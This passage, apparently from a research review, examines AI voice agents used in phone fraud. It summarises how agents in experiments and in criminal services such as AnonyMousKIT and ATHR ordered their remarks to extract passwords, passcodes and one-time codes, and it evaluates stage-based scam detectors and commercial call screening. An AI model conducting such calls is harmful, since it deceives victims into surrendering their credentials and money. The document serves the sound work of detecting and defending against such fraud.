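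The team tried five scams five times each on real websites, and nine of the 25 attempts (36%) succeeded. In many of the scams, most failures came from transcription errors, such as a misheard password. The bank transfer also required the agent to navigate a complicated website. Later models are much better at operating websites, so the success rate is out of date, but the structure of the calls is still useful.

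The bank transfer scam succeeded in only one of five attempts, and the paper prints a transcript of that attempt. In its first remark, the agent gives a name, says it is calling from the bank, mentions unusual activity and asks for the username and password. When the victim is confused, the agent gives much the same reason and asks again. After receiving the login details, it asks for the one-time code the bank has sent to the victim's device.

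The agent gives the greeting, the problem and the first request in a single remark, and Wood and colleagues' method would record only one of the three. The agent may have combined them because of its instructions, and it does not need to spend longer on the story when the victim never doubts it.

The agent also never asks for money. Once it has the code, it takes another 20 actions in the browser, including choosing a recipient, entering an amount and submitting the transfer. The whole fraud took 183 seconds. The payment stage takes place on a website, so it leaves nothing in the conversation for a detector to find.

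The tax scam in the same experiment required the victim to hand over a gift card, so the missing request is a feature of account-takeover frauds, not of AI callers in general.

### Comparisons with human operators

Figueiredo and colleagues did not compare ViKing with human callers, because they could not spare people to make hundreds of calls. The experiment with 4,100 participants described earlier did compare AI and human callers, and its result is stated in its title, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*.

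In the text conversations studied in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, participants reported significantly more trust in a model than in human operators (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference). They also complied with the model's requests more often (46% compared with 18%). These conversations took place over days, so the model's advantage may not carry over to a two-minute phone call.

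An AI can match or exceed a person's results without using the same methods. A caller who explains the problem at length can be as persuasive as one who asks for the password at once. If models succeed mainly by winning trust, their calls may contain more warmth and less anger than the scam-baiting recordings.

The listening test by Bhatti and colleagues shows how people use emotion to decide whether a voice is human. Listeners scored 37.5%, but this understates their ability because the researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. A separate analysis found that listeners had almost no ability to tell human and AI voices apart, which is a fairer summary than saying they did worse than chance.

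Listeners tended to treat expressive speech, pauses and filler words as human, and flat or very smooth speech as artificial. "Human" was the most common answer for all four urgent synthetic clips and two of the four calm ones. But the synthetic clip that fooled the most listeners (73%) was a calm call from a bank, so urgency is not necessary to fool people. The same habits made listeners misjudge real people, and "AI" was the most common answer for five of the eight human recordings. The nine of the 22 listeners who had taken cybersecurity training did about as badly as the rest.

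These results seem to conflict with the reports of the ViKing participants, most of whom said they had recognised a machine early, but the two tasks were very different. The ViKing participants gave their answers after the researchers had told them the truth. They had also spoken to a live agent, which can interrupt or misunderstand, and just over half noticed occasional or frequent lags. A recorded clip has no response delays. People may therefore recognise an AI by how it takes turns, even when its voice alone would fool them.

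### AI-run calls to owners of stolen phones

Investigators have also found criminals using voice agents. The most detailed account is *Exposing AnonyMousKIT*, published by the security company SOCRadar in August 2026. AnonyMousKIT is an online service that helps people who have stolen Apple devices switch off Activation Lock, which keeps a device unusable until someone removes the owner's account. Subscribers enter the owner's details and pay for each email, text, WhatsApp message or phone call.

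A flaw in the service's code let the investigators read many of its records. They recovered details of 200 calls made by AI agents between August 2025 and May 2026, along with 55 transcripts and the agents' instructions. Of the 200 calls, 179 went to numbers in Brazil. The agents used older OpenAI models and all posed as Alice from Apple Support.

SOCRadar published one transcript, with personal details removed. The times below are estimates from the English translation, assuming the 2.5 words per second typical of human scammers. They include the owner's ten-second pause before confirming ownership but not the agent's delays.

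| Agent's remark | Purpose | Estimated end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greeting, notice that Apple is recording the call | 8 seconds |
| 2 | Offer to recover the lost device, question about ownership | 18 seconds |
| 3 | Request for the device's passcode | 33 seconds |
| 4 and 5 | Request for the missing digits, confirmation | Not estimated |
| 6 | Explanation of the case, question about a text message | Not estimated |
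| 7 | Instruction to open the link in the message | Not estimated |

The agent first gives a short pretext, naming Apple and mentioning the lost device, but it explains the case only after it has the passcode. It then says that someone brought the phone to an Apple shop to have the lock removed, and that the staff kept it. This departs from the usual human order, in which the explanation comes first.

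A brief explanation is enough, probably because the owner already knows that the phone is missing. The theft replaces the problem stage of the script. Emails and text messages from the same service may also have prepared the owner for the call.

The operator's written instructions set out the same steps in the same order, including the late explanation, so the model was following a script. The transcript can't show what order the model would have used if the operator had given it only a goal.

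The call also contains no threat, deadline or sign of anger. The agent offers to return something valuable to a person who has just lost it, and when the owner takes 24 seconds to answer the question about the text message, the transcript shows no attempt to hurry them. A detector that looked for fear or urgency would have found very little in this call, though the other 54 transcripts may show more pressure.

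Most of the calls seem to have failed. The owner hung up in 100, 48 ended after a silence, 24 went unanswered, and 28 met a busy line or a technical error. That accounts for all 200 calls, so none ended as the instructions intended, with the agent hanging up after checking the code. SOCRadar concludes that the criminals obtained the credentials in the printed call, but The Hacker News points out that the investigators give no total for captured passcodes.

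The median call lasted 22 seconds, which by the estimate above is long enough for the greeting and the question about ownership but not for the request that follows. A typical recording from this operation would therefore contain only an opening that an honest support call might share. The criminals could tolerate so many failures because each call cost them less than ten cents.

### A written script on a crime platform

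Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) describes a second service, called ATHR, which sells for $4,000 plus a tenth of the profits. Its customers email fake security alerts that include a phone number. When a victim calls, the system connects them to a human operator or an AI agent. While they talk, the victim enters details on a fake website, and an operator can change the page to match the conversation.

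The AI agent follows a script with ten sections. It confirms why the victim is calling, describes suspicious activity on the account, asks about an unfamiliar phone number and starts a supposed recovery process. It ends by asking for a six-digit verification code. This sequence is close to the order human scammers follow, which is greeting, problem, instructions and request. It is much closer to that order than the call about the stolen phone.

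The match is limited evidence. Abnormal AI, which sells protection against such emails, saw the script on the platform but published no transcripts of calls. A victim who interrupts or asks questions could push the agent off its script. The platform's dashboard showed 243 interactions but not how many the AI handled.

The two services also order the stages differently. In one script the agent explains the problem before it asks for a secret, and in the other it asks first. Both sets of instructions specify what the agent does and in what order, so the difference reflects the operators' choices, and a third operator could choose another order.

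### Human calls with AI behind them

The cryptocurrency fraud in Rapid7's *Operation ASTERIX* (2026) also relied on AI, but the investigators believe that people spoke to the victims after automatic diallers placed the calls. Rapid7, another security company, found the operator's files on an exposed server. The operator had used AI coding assistants to clean lists of phone numbers, run scripts and work on fake software.

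They reason partly from the operation's small size. One of its control panels had logged only 20 look-ups of potential victims and six phishing emails in about two weeks. But low volume is weak evidence of a human caller, since the AI agents in the stolen-phone scheme made only 200 calls in nine months. The recovered tools that Rapid7 described are stronger evidence, because they include telephone systems and diallers but no voice agent.

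Before calling, the operation checked which phone numbers belonged to customers of a cryptocurrency exchange; in one German list, 43,066 of 316,002 numbers did. It then sent victims an email that opened a fake support case and contained a verification code. The caller could mention the case, the code and the victim's personal details, so the email and the call seemed to confirm each other.

Depending on the story, the caller would tell the victim to install a fake wallet app, complete a fake security check or enter the wallet's recovery phrase, a list of words that lets anyone who has it control the money. The call would therefore contain a greeting, a problem and instructions, but the theft could happen on the victim's computer. This account of the calls is a reconstruction, because the investigators recovered no call logs.

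The caller in this operation was probably human, and nobody on the phone could hear any of the AI's work. Counting the case as an AI-run call would therefore make human and AI scammers look more alike than the evidence supports.

A version of the Apple fraud run by people helps separate the effect of the AI from that of the scam. The security news site Krebs on Security (2025) described a video of scammers targeting a musician in California. They first flooded his device with notifications by trying to reset his Apple password. Then a man who called himself Michael Keen phoned from what looked like Apple's number. The musician himself said that someone was trying to change his password, and the caller calmly replied that Apple would investigate.

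Here, as in the AI's calls, the victim already had a problem to worry about when the phone rang, and the human scammer showed no more anger than the AI did. The AI's calm tone and short explanation may therefore have nothing to do with AI. They suit any fraud that imitates a help desk to get a password or code.

### Calls too short for the signature

A short call to obtain a code is hard to detect by its stages, even when the caller follows a fixed script. In the stolen-phone transcript, the agent asks for the passcode in its third remark. A detector that assigned one stage to each remark and waited for greeting, problem, instructions and request would need at least four remarks, so it could not flag the call before the agent asked for the passcode.

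A hidden Markov model is more flexible, but one trained on human calls would expect a slower pace. In the refund scams, the chance of a change of stage from one remark to the next was only about 17%. To move from a greeting to a reason and then to a request by the third remark, a call has to change stage twice in a row. Before considering the words, the model would give two such changes a probability of roughly

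0.17 × 0.17 ≈ 0.03

The caller's words could still outweigh this expectation, since a request for a passcode looks nothing like a greeting. But the model would then be identifying the fraud by what the caller asked for, and what it had learned about the usual sequence would make the right answer less likely. Training it on short calls would correct the pace it expects, but would give it fewer remarks from which to learn an order.

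The end of the call could also mislead a detector. If the detector recognised only payments as requests, it would treat the call as ending after the instructions. In the earlier worked example, a call that ended there was no evidence for or against fraud.

A request for a password, device passcode or verification code can still be enough alone to expose a caller who claims to be from Apple. Apple says in guidance cited by The Hacker News that it never asks for these to provide support. This rule may not apply to callers who claim to be from other companies, which might legitimately use a one-time code to verify a customer's identity.

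Even a detector that reacted immediately to the request would have little time. In the printed call, the agent finishes asking for the passcode after about half a minute, and the owner then starts to read it out. The social security scammer in the baiting recordings took longer, asking for the victim's number about a minute after his greeting.

### The shortage of recordings

None of the three investigations of criminal services published a recording of an AI agent talking to a victim. SOCRadar printed one transcript out of 55. The ATHR platform has places to view a transcript and a recording of each call, but Abnormal AI showed neither. Decoy phone lines like the one LSCM built in Hong Kong could collect such calls without a scam-baiter's performance or editing.

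The 55 transcripts would be an obvious first test of a stage model on real AI-run fraud, though most of them probably follow one script, since 178 of the 200 calls used the same Portuguese-speaking persona. Even a model that recognised them all might miss an AI agent posing as a bank, because the transcripts show only how one criminal service talks to the owners of stolen phones.

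## Tests of detectors that use the stages of a scam

Researchers have tested stage-based detectors on victims' reports, recordings of human scammers, and conversations written by language models. The value of such a test depends largely on which honest calls it includes, and some tests include none.

### A detector built on one script

*SCRIPTMIND* uses 571 Korean calls from 2015 to 2019 in which scammers posed as prosecutors. Two crime profilers labelled the scammers' remarks from a set of 44 intentions, such as confirming the victim's name or asking for a bank balance. Their agreement was very high, at 0.91.

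To compare the order of these intentions with chance, the researchers calculated a residual for each pair, based on how often one came directly after the other:

residual = (observed count − expected count) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose that 500 of 20,000 remarks state the purpose of the call, and another 500 are questions about whether the victim knows a certain suspect. In a random order, the question would come directly after the statement about 500 × 500 ÷ 20,000 = 12.5 times, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. In the real calls, this happened 291 times. The residual is the difference between the actual and expected counts, measured in standard deviations. It would be about 79 with these invented totals, and the researchers reported 69.

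They found that 251 of the 1,936 possible pairs of intentions (44 × 44) had a residual of 2 or more. Chance alone would produce about 45 such pairs, so most of the 251 probably reflect real habits.

Certain steps in the calls strongly tend to follow one another, but the overall order varies too much to support the researchers' conclusion that scammers carry out the same intentions in a fixed order. In three of the 28 strongest pairs of steps, the scammer returns to an earlier stage. For example, scammers told victims that the police had seized accounts in their names and then went back to asking whether they knew about the accounts 166 times. Two steps in the supposed interview, asking which banks the victim uses and warning that other accounts may be frozen, came in either order about equally often. The researchers did not test whether real investigators' interviews show similar patterns.

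To build the detector, the researchers cut the scam calls into 11,356 partial conversations and added the same number of honest ones, in which a police officer summons someone to the station. They then fine-tuned several small language models (trained them further) on these examples to recognise a scam, predict the scammer's next remark and explain the intention behind it. The best was EEVE, a Korean model with 10.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It classified 98% of the test items correctly, up from 71% before fine-tuning.

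The paper gives false positives as a share of all test items, half of which are honest. This follows from its result for one untrained model, which called every item a scam but is listed with false positives of 0.50 rather than 1.00. Doubling a model's figure therefore gives the share of honest items it flagged, so EEVE's 0.01 means a false positive rate of about 2%. Doubling the figure for missed scams likewise gives the share of scams that the model missed.

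| Model | Accuracy | Honest items flagged | Scams missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEVE 10.8B, fine-tuned | 98% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 80% | 2% | 38% |
| Midm 2.0 Base, fine-tuned | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 90% | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, untrained | 70% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, untrained | 67% | 66% | 0% |

Because of rounding, the share of honest items that EEVE wrongly flagged could be from 1% to 3%, a difference that matters on ordinary phone lines, where most calls are honest. The commercial models, which are now old, caught practically every scam but also flagged many of the police summonses, apparently because they treated any call from an authority about a crime as suspicious. Fine-tuning removed most of these false alarms, though some models then missed a large share of the scams.

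### The honest police calls

The paper does not explain how the researchers made the 11,356 honest dialogues. It prints two, which are very similar. In both, a traffic officer called Sergeant Lee Cheol-soo phones about drunk driving, arranges a Friday visit and reminds the person to bring identification. He works at Gangnam police station in one and in Gimhae, a city at the opposite end of the country, in the other. Someone probably filled in a template or had a language model write the dialogues.

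If the other items resemble the printed ones, the detector could have learned to separate scam calls from honest ones using only clues that are easier than the stages of the scam. The printed scam items come from transcripts of real calls in which markers such as "[address]" replace personal details, while the honest items contain full names and places. The scam items are also fragments that break off mid-call, while the honest dialogues run from hello to goodbye.

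GPT-4o's score of 90% is some evidence that the content matters too, since the model had no training on these items and could not have learned their quirks. But the content is also easy to tell apart, because the honest officer wants to arrange an appointment while the false prosecutor asks about bank accounts. A harder test would include a real investigator, or a bank's fraud department, asking about a suspicious account.

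The average scam call supplied about 20 items. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers split the items between training and testing, so fragments of one call may be in both sets. If so, EEVE could have recognised some of the test calls from its training.

Fine-tuning taught EEVE some of the script, making it better at predicting the scammer's next remark. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score for matching the meaning of the real remark rose from 0.42 to 0.68, while GPT-4o scored 0.45. Another language model assigned the scores, which closely followed those of two human experts. However, the researchers did not train a version of EEVE only to classify the items, so we can't tell whether learning the script made it a better detector or whether the same examples with plain "scam" and "honest" labels would have worked as well.

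### Warning people with the next line of the script

The researchers also tested whether predictions of this kind would help people. They recruited 98 adults and analysed the results of 90, in three groups of 30. Everyone listened to the same acted scam call in five stages and rated their suspicion from 1 to 7 after each stage. One group received no warnings, another received a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and the third received a prediction of the scammer's next remark at every stage.

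| Stage | No warning | Single warning | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| Alleged involvement | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| Recorded investigation | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| Financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Notice of summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The groups differed significantly only in the last two stages, where the predictions were barely more effective than the single warning. The researchers nevertheless conclude that single warnings have no significant effect, because the single-warning group's average over the whole call was close to the average of the group without warnings. But this average includes three stages that came before the warning. The predictions were also better than a working system's would be, since the researchers had picked accurate ones. And nobody heard an honest call, so the experiment can't show how much needless suspicion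 such warnings would cause.

The group without warnings grew less suspicious as the story went on and became more suspicious again only when the caller asked about money. The request seems to be the clearest sign of a scam for both listeners and detectors.

### Predicting when a scam will end

The detector in *SCRIPTMIND* classifies whether a conversation is a scam. *PreScam* tests whether a model can tell how far a known scam has progressed. Language models reconstructed its 11,573 conversations from victims' reports. After each round of engagement, the model being tested estimates the risk that the last stage, termination, comes next.

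The paper describes the termination as the critical phase, in which the scammer may ask for payment. But the instructions used to build the data define the termination as the outcome, such as the victim losing money, the victim seeing through the scam or the scammer disappearing. The scammer could therefore demand gift cards in the last round of engagement, and the termination would record only that the victim paid. A warning one round before the termination may come too late to stop the payment.

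The main measure is the AUC, or area under the curve. Take one moment at random from those just before a termination and another from those that are not. The AUC is the chance that the model gives the first a higher risk:

AUC = P(risk just before the end > risk at an earlier moment)

Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. AUC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so a high AUC does not mean that an alarm set at any particular threshold works well.

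| Method | Information used | AUC | Rounds of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn number | Only how many rounds have passed | 77.6% | 1.76 |
| Word counts | Words and two-word phrases | 81.1% | 1.58 |
| Averaged word vectors | Words in no order | 81.6% | 1.57 |
| LSTM | Words in order | 79.5% | 1.73 |
| Transformer trained from scratch | Words in order | 79.6% | 1.71 |
| BERT | Words in order, after training on general text | 83.4% | 1.50 |
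| Four untrained language models | The conversation so far | 63.3% to 69.9% | 1.33 to 2.03 |

A method that uses only the turn number, ignoring what was said, does well. Most of the conversations have three to five rounds of engagement, so by the fourth round the end is usually near. The method's score is close to the best result, and BERT, a language model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task, scores less than six percentage points higher. Wood and colleagues did not test a turn-number baseline for their stage tracker.

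The untrained language models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, did worse than the clock baseline. They had no examples showing how long these conversations usually last, which probably explains part of the gap.

The last column of the table gives the average number of rounds between the alarm and the termination. For each method, the researchers set the threshold so that the alarm went off at 10% of the moments other than those just before the termination. Every conversation is a scam, so these "false" alarms are correct warnings that came earlier than the model was supposed to give them, and the 10% doesn't measure how often the alarm would go off on honest calls.

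This makes the lead times hard to interpret. Grok 4.1 Fast gave the longest warning, 2.03 rounds, but had the lowest AUC, while BERT had the highest AUC but gave only 1.50 rounds of warning. A model that is poor at judging how far a scam has gone will sometimes raise the alarm in the opening rounds, which lengthens its average warning. The paper also doesn't explain how it counts scams with no alarm. An alarm based on the turn number goes off at the same round in every conversation, so it would miss the shorter scams, and its average of 1.76 may come only from the longer ones.

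We also can't convert the rounds into seconds, because almost a third of the cases are employment scams, which can take days of messages, and each round is a language model's summary of part of a victim's account. The victims knew how the scam ended when they wrote their accounts, and the model's input included the ending, so hindsight may have made the early rounds sound more suspicious than they were at the time.

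### What the order adds to the words

A detector could catch scams by their words alone, without modeling the stages. Researchers can measure what the order of the stages adds by removing or shuffling it and seeing how much worse the detector performs. None of these studies shuffled the stages of whole calls, but several include similar comparisons.

In *PreScam*, the method that averages the words and ignores their order did better than the LSTM and the small transformer, which both use word order. Order may still be useful, because those two networks had to learn language from a few thousand conversations, and BERT, which also uses order, did better than all of them. But BERT's advantage could come from its earlier training on general text. The word-based methods may also pick up how far a conversation has gone, because longer conversations contain more different words.

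Lee and colleagues compared stages and words more directly, using their 5,645 model-written Chinese calls. After each remark by the scammer, a program predicted whether he would soon ask for information or money. They gave the program only the stages so far, only the words, or both.

The simplest method applies a table of transition probabilities repeatedly to estimate the chance of reaching each harm, without access to the words of the call. The other methods in the table below are neural networks. The first two columns of results give the chance that a method assigns a higher risk to a call that reaches the harm than to one that doesn't. The last column gives average precision, which is high when the method ranks the moments just before a demand for money as the riskiest.

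| Input | Reaches request for information | Reaches demand for money | Demand for money in next remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (chance level) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Transition table | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Stages so far | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Words so far | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Words and stages | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.59 |

The order of the stages helps predict an immediate demand for money. With the transition table alone, the program scored 0.39, compared with 0.02 for chance. But the words contain nearly all of the same information and more, and adding the stages to them changed the results by at most 0.01.

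Fine-tuned language models seemed to gain more. GPT-4.1 mini's average precision in predicting a demand for money in the next remark rose from 0.51 with words alone to 0.67 when it also had the stages. But language models had assigned those stage labels with access to the whole call, so the label on an early remark could reflect what happened later. A live system would have to work out the stages itself. When a separate classifier supplied the labels, GPT-4.1 mini's score fell to 0.30, well below its score with words alone. Qwen2.5, a smaller model, kept some of its gain, scoring 0.16 with the classifier's labels compared with 0.09 with words alone.

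That classifier was reasonably good, with an average F1 score of 0.75 across the stages, but its mistakes still hurt GPT-4.1 mini's performance more than the stages helped. Trackers for human calls may have the same problem, since the one Wood and colleagues built identified the exact stage only about half the time.

Vo and colleagues tested order in a different way, with sound and with honest conversations included. Their detector cuts a call into two-second pieces and gives a fraud score to each window of five pieces. It then averages the scores, giving more weight to the higher ones:

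call score = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Here y is a window's score and w its weight. Each weight depends only on the scores, so reordering the windows would not change the result. The detector achieved an AUC of 99.5% without using the order of the stages. A version that processed the whole call in sequence reached 99.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Order within the ten-second windows did matter, since the AUC fell to 96.5% when the researchers removed the part of the network that tracks it. But ten seconds holds only a remark or two, so this part was probably picking up the order of sounds and words rather than stages. The results were also so close to perfect that stage order could hardly have improved them.

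The history of a conversation can still help detect a scam that takes a long time. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, built a detector for text chats that keeps a running summary of the conversation. On a collection of romance scams, it raised the alarm after about nine messages on average, compared with about 14 without the summary. Removing the summary removes both the content of earlier messages and their order, so the test shows that memory helps but doesn't show whether the order matters.

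Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, analysed 1,115 real conversations in which bank staff questioned customers about suspicious payments. Their program identified which of 18 kinds of scam the customer had met, and used the phase of the conversation to delay classification during greetings and identity checks. This delay and extra training examples written by a language model raised the average F1 score from 65 to 71. The researchers report only the combined effect, so the phases may account for much or little of the gain. The scammer isn't on the line, so these are the phases of an honest call, not of a scam.

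### Detectors trained on machine-written scams

Many detectors are trained on conversations written by language models, which are cheap to produce and contain no private calls. But a model may write scams and honest conversations in different styles. A detector trained and tested on the same collection can then score well by telling the styles apart.

Vo and colleagues checked for one such difference by training a very simple classifier on only the length of each conversation. Three training runs combined gave an AUC of 86% on their scripted English calls. One of the runs seems to have learned the relation backwards, but the combined result shows that length and fraud are strongly linked in this collection. Real scam calls and honest calls can both last 20 seconds or an hour. If the scripts differ this much in length, they probably differ in vocabulary and rhythm too, and the detector's 99.5%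 may partly reflect those differences.

Results on a second collection support this suspicion. The researchers trained and tested nearly the same design on TeleAntiFraud-28K, the Chinese collection from which Lee and colleagues took their calls. Its accuracy was 71%, compared with 97% on the English calls. The language, the speech encoder and the amount of audio also changed, so we can't say how much of the drop comes from the scripts. Still, accuracy differed so much between the two synthetic collections that neither figure is a good estimate for real calls.

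Small collections of human calls can also be too easy to classify, and Eren and colleagues warn that this may partly explain their nearly perfect scores on Turkish calls. In the same test, transcripts corrected by native speakers gave almost the same results as uncorrected ones, apparently because the models needed only a few revealing words, most of which were transcribed correctly.

A better test would train a detector on human scammers and then try it on machine-written scams, or the reverse. None of these studies did quite that. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025) tested five general-purpose language models on authentic and synthetic calls, and they caught 98% to 100% of the scams in each set. This is encouraging because the models were prompted rather than trained on either set, so they had no chance to learn one generator's style. But they also often flagged legitimate calls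 as scams, and a model that flags calls too readily can easily catch nearly every scam.

The benchmark that Adnan and colleagues released has 278 conversations, 18 of them written by language models. The detector classified 97.8% of the whole set correctly. It could have failed on a third of the machine-written conversations and still scored over 95%, so the overall score is weak evidence of how well it handles AI scammers.

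Li, Manickam and colleagues (2025) found in *Talking Like a Phisher* that rewording by language models also lowered the accuracy of transcript classifiers. Stages might survive rewording better than vocabulary does, but none of the stage-based detectors has been tested against it.

### How early an alarm can come

The detector built by Vo and colleagues gives its first score after ten seconds and a new one every two seconds. Its AUC was 95.3% after ten seconds, 98.4% after 20 and 99.6% after a minute.

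The ten-second result is surprisingly good, because ten seconds of speech at 2.5 words per second is only about 25 words, shared between two people. In that time, the agent in the AI-run Apple call that SOCRadar published would have got through its greeting and a notice about recording, and just begun its offer to find the phone. Nothing in those words distinguishes the call from a real support call. If a detector can reliably recognise a scam that early, either the scripts reach the scam much sooner than that agent did or the detector is using something other than the progress of the fraud.

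The low accuracy of early alarms is clearer in tests that count false alarms. In *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, 95% to 100% of the alarms on synthetic calls were correct when the models judged a call after it had ended. For most of the models, this fell to between 70% and 77% when they judged a call in progress. If half of the calls were honest and the models caught every scam, those models flagged between 30% and 43% of the honest calls.

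Part of the reason is simply that a live detector gets many chances to be wrong. Suppose it has a 2% chance of a false alarm each time it checks an honest call, and that it checks ten times. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

In practice the errors would cluster, since a call that looks suspicious at one moment will probably still look suspicious at the next. The true figure would therefore be lower, but still above 2%. This also affects the 98% accuracy in *SCRIPTMIND*, because the printed honest dialogues are complete, whereas a live system would have to judge an honest officer before he had explained what he wanted.

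That study doesn't report accuracy by stage, so it can't show how early its detector would raise an alarm. In one promising example from the paper, the scammer says there has been a problem and asks whether the victim knows a certain woman. The fine-tuned model identifies the scam from that alone, well before any question about money, while the version without fine-tuning classifies the call as honest. Asking about a stranger is a distinctive opening of this script, so a detector trained on it can react early, but it would have nothing to recognise if the caller used a different story.

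A stage-based alarm has only a few remarks in which to act. In the calls that Lee and colleagues analysed, a scammer who had not yet asked for information had a 45% chance of doing so within his next three remarks. Systems designed for long chats are too slow for this. The one by Adnan and colleagues first examines the whole conversation after three messages, then every two to five messages depending on the threat. In the Apple call, the agent asked for the passcode in its third remark.

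## Screening live calls, where most calls are honest

Google and South Korea's main phone companies already offer software that monitors live calls and warns the user if one sounds like a scam. Google's version, Scam Detection, began as a test in the United States in late 2024. By December 2026 it covered eligible Pixel phones in 15 markets and some Samsung phones in four countries, according to *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* (Sharma, 2026).

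Users have to turn on Google's Scam Detection. It runs on the phone itself, beeps to let both people know it is on, and never analyses calls with the user's contacts. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* gives the example of a caller who demands gift cards to complete a delivery. Google's later post, *Staying One Step Ahead*, refers to speech patterns common in fraud. Neither post explains whether the order of the caller's remarks matters. Google's help page, *Use Scam Detection*, warns that the feature isn't 100% accurate, but it gives no error rates and doesn't mention AI callers.

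Google has some reason for secrecy, since scammers could use a detailed description to avoid the alarm. A false positive rate would help them much less.

Independent tests of Scam Detection are few and small. In Android Authority's *I easily scammed Google's new Scam Detection feature*, a reporter tried the first test version with a colleague who posed as a bank employee, offered a prize and asked for a wire transfer. The phone gave no warning, even when the reporter read out his social security number. Google then supplied a script that was supposed to trigger the alarm, and it did so in one of two attempts. Google said the feature had missed the earlier attempts because the colleague wasn't a realistic enough scammer. That may be true, and the version tested is now old. The technology blog Jetstream got a warning in a later trial in Japan.

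Larger comparisons of phones don't establish how well they detect scam calls. *Mobile Device Security Scorecard* (West and Hennessy, 2025) reports that none of six phones detected the more advanced phishing attempts, but it combines the results for calls, emails and texts. Google commissioned Leviathan Security Group's *October 2025 Mobile Platform Security & Fraud Prevention Assessment* (2025), whose summary has no detection rates. An earlier Google-funded comparison covered only features that are on by default, which would exclude Scam Detection for calls.

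### The Korean services

The Korean companies disclose a little more. Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Surging Over Lunar New Year, Detected in Real Time* describes the services of Samsung and the three phone companies. All of these services analyse calls on the handset itself. Financial News' *SKT* (2025) and GSMA's *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025) add details about SK Telecom and LG Uplus.

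| Service | What it analyses | Published accuracy | Synthetic voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Conversation, speech patterns | None | No information |
| Samsung | Content of calls from unknown numbers | None | No information |
| SK Telecom | Keywords, conversation patterns | None | No information |
| KT | Wording in context, voices of reported criminals | 91.6% | Has a detector |
| LG Uplus | Wording, voices of reported criminals | 95% | Has a detector |

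None of these accounts gives a false positive rate or mentions stages. SK Telecom's "conversation patterns" could include the order of the stages, but LG Uplus uses a small language model to judge whether a conversation is likely to be fraud. KT's latest version, released in November 2026, also analyses the caller's manner of speaking, according to Edaily's *Catching Voice Phishing by Analysing Even Manner of Speech and Voice* (2026).

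Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection with Speaker Recognition* reports 91.6% accuracy and 14.6 million analysed calls for the first half of 2025. The accuracy figure probably isn't the share of all those calls that KT classified correctly. If it were, KT would have misjudged 1.2 million calls, more than software that never raised an alarm would have.

An earlier figure suggests another meaning, the share of alarms that were right. In its first two months, the service reached 90.3% on 1,528 calls that it had flagged and KT could check. According to Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage*, 392 of the calls came from numbers on a police blacklist or from people posing as prosecutors or police. KT does not explain how it confirmed the rest. Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean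 Phones* credits KT with admitting to false alarms at all, but notes that it didn't say how many there were.

### How rare fraud turns good detectors into bad alarms

The share of alarms that are right depends on both how common fraud is and how good the detector is. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 calls are scams, and that a detector catches 98% of scams and wrongly flags 2% of honest calls, about the error rates of the best model in *SCRIPTMIND*.

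true alarms: 50 × 0.98 = 49

false alarms: 9,950 × 0.02 = 199

share of alarms that are right: 49 ÷ (49 + 199) ≈ 20%

Only about one alarm in five is right, although the detector classifies 98% of calls correctly. A false positive rate of 0.1% would produce only about 10 false alarms, and five alarms in six would be right. Even with the ratio of 75 to 1 from the earlier worked example, a flagged call would have only a 27% chance of being a scam, because honest calls are 199 times as common as scam calls.

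The assumed fraud share may also be too high. KT estimated that it prevented 16 billion won of losses in its first two months, which equals the 392 confirmed calls times the average loss of 41 million won. If KT calculated its estimate of 71 billion won for the first half of 2025 in the same way, it confirmed about 1,700 scams among 14.6 million calls, or one in 8,400. The true share is probably higher, since many scams go unconfirmed. But if it were one in 8,400, only about one in ten alarms would be correct, even with the detector that has a 0.1% false positive rate.

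A company can reduce false alarms by warning only when it is almost certain. Google told Android Authority that it prefers this approach because people who get needless warnings learn to ignore them. But a stricter threshold also misses more scams. If it lowered the catch rate from 98% to 80% and the false positive rate from 2% to 0.1%, four in five alarms would be right, but the detector would miss ten of the 50 scams instead of one.

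Another remedy is to analyse fewer honest calls. Google skips calls from contacts, and SK Telecom also skips calls from registered business numbers. If such a rule removed 8,000 honest calls and no scams, the detector with a 2% false positive rate would raise 39 false alarms instead of 199, and more than half of its alarms would be correct. However, many of the remaining honest calls would be from unfamiliar banks, collectors and officials, so the false positive rate on them might be higher. Scammers could also avoid analysis by faking a contact's number. Google has a separate feature to detect such calls, which has flagged more than a million suspected fakes since June 2026, according to Sharma.

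False alarms matter more when a warning has effects beyond the user's screen. SK Telecom's app labels the caller's number as phishing unless the user rejects the warning, and LG Uplus can now text relatives whom the user has registered, as Jung (2026) reports in *We Text Your Family If Voice Phishing Is Suspected*.

### Honest calls that follow the same stages

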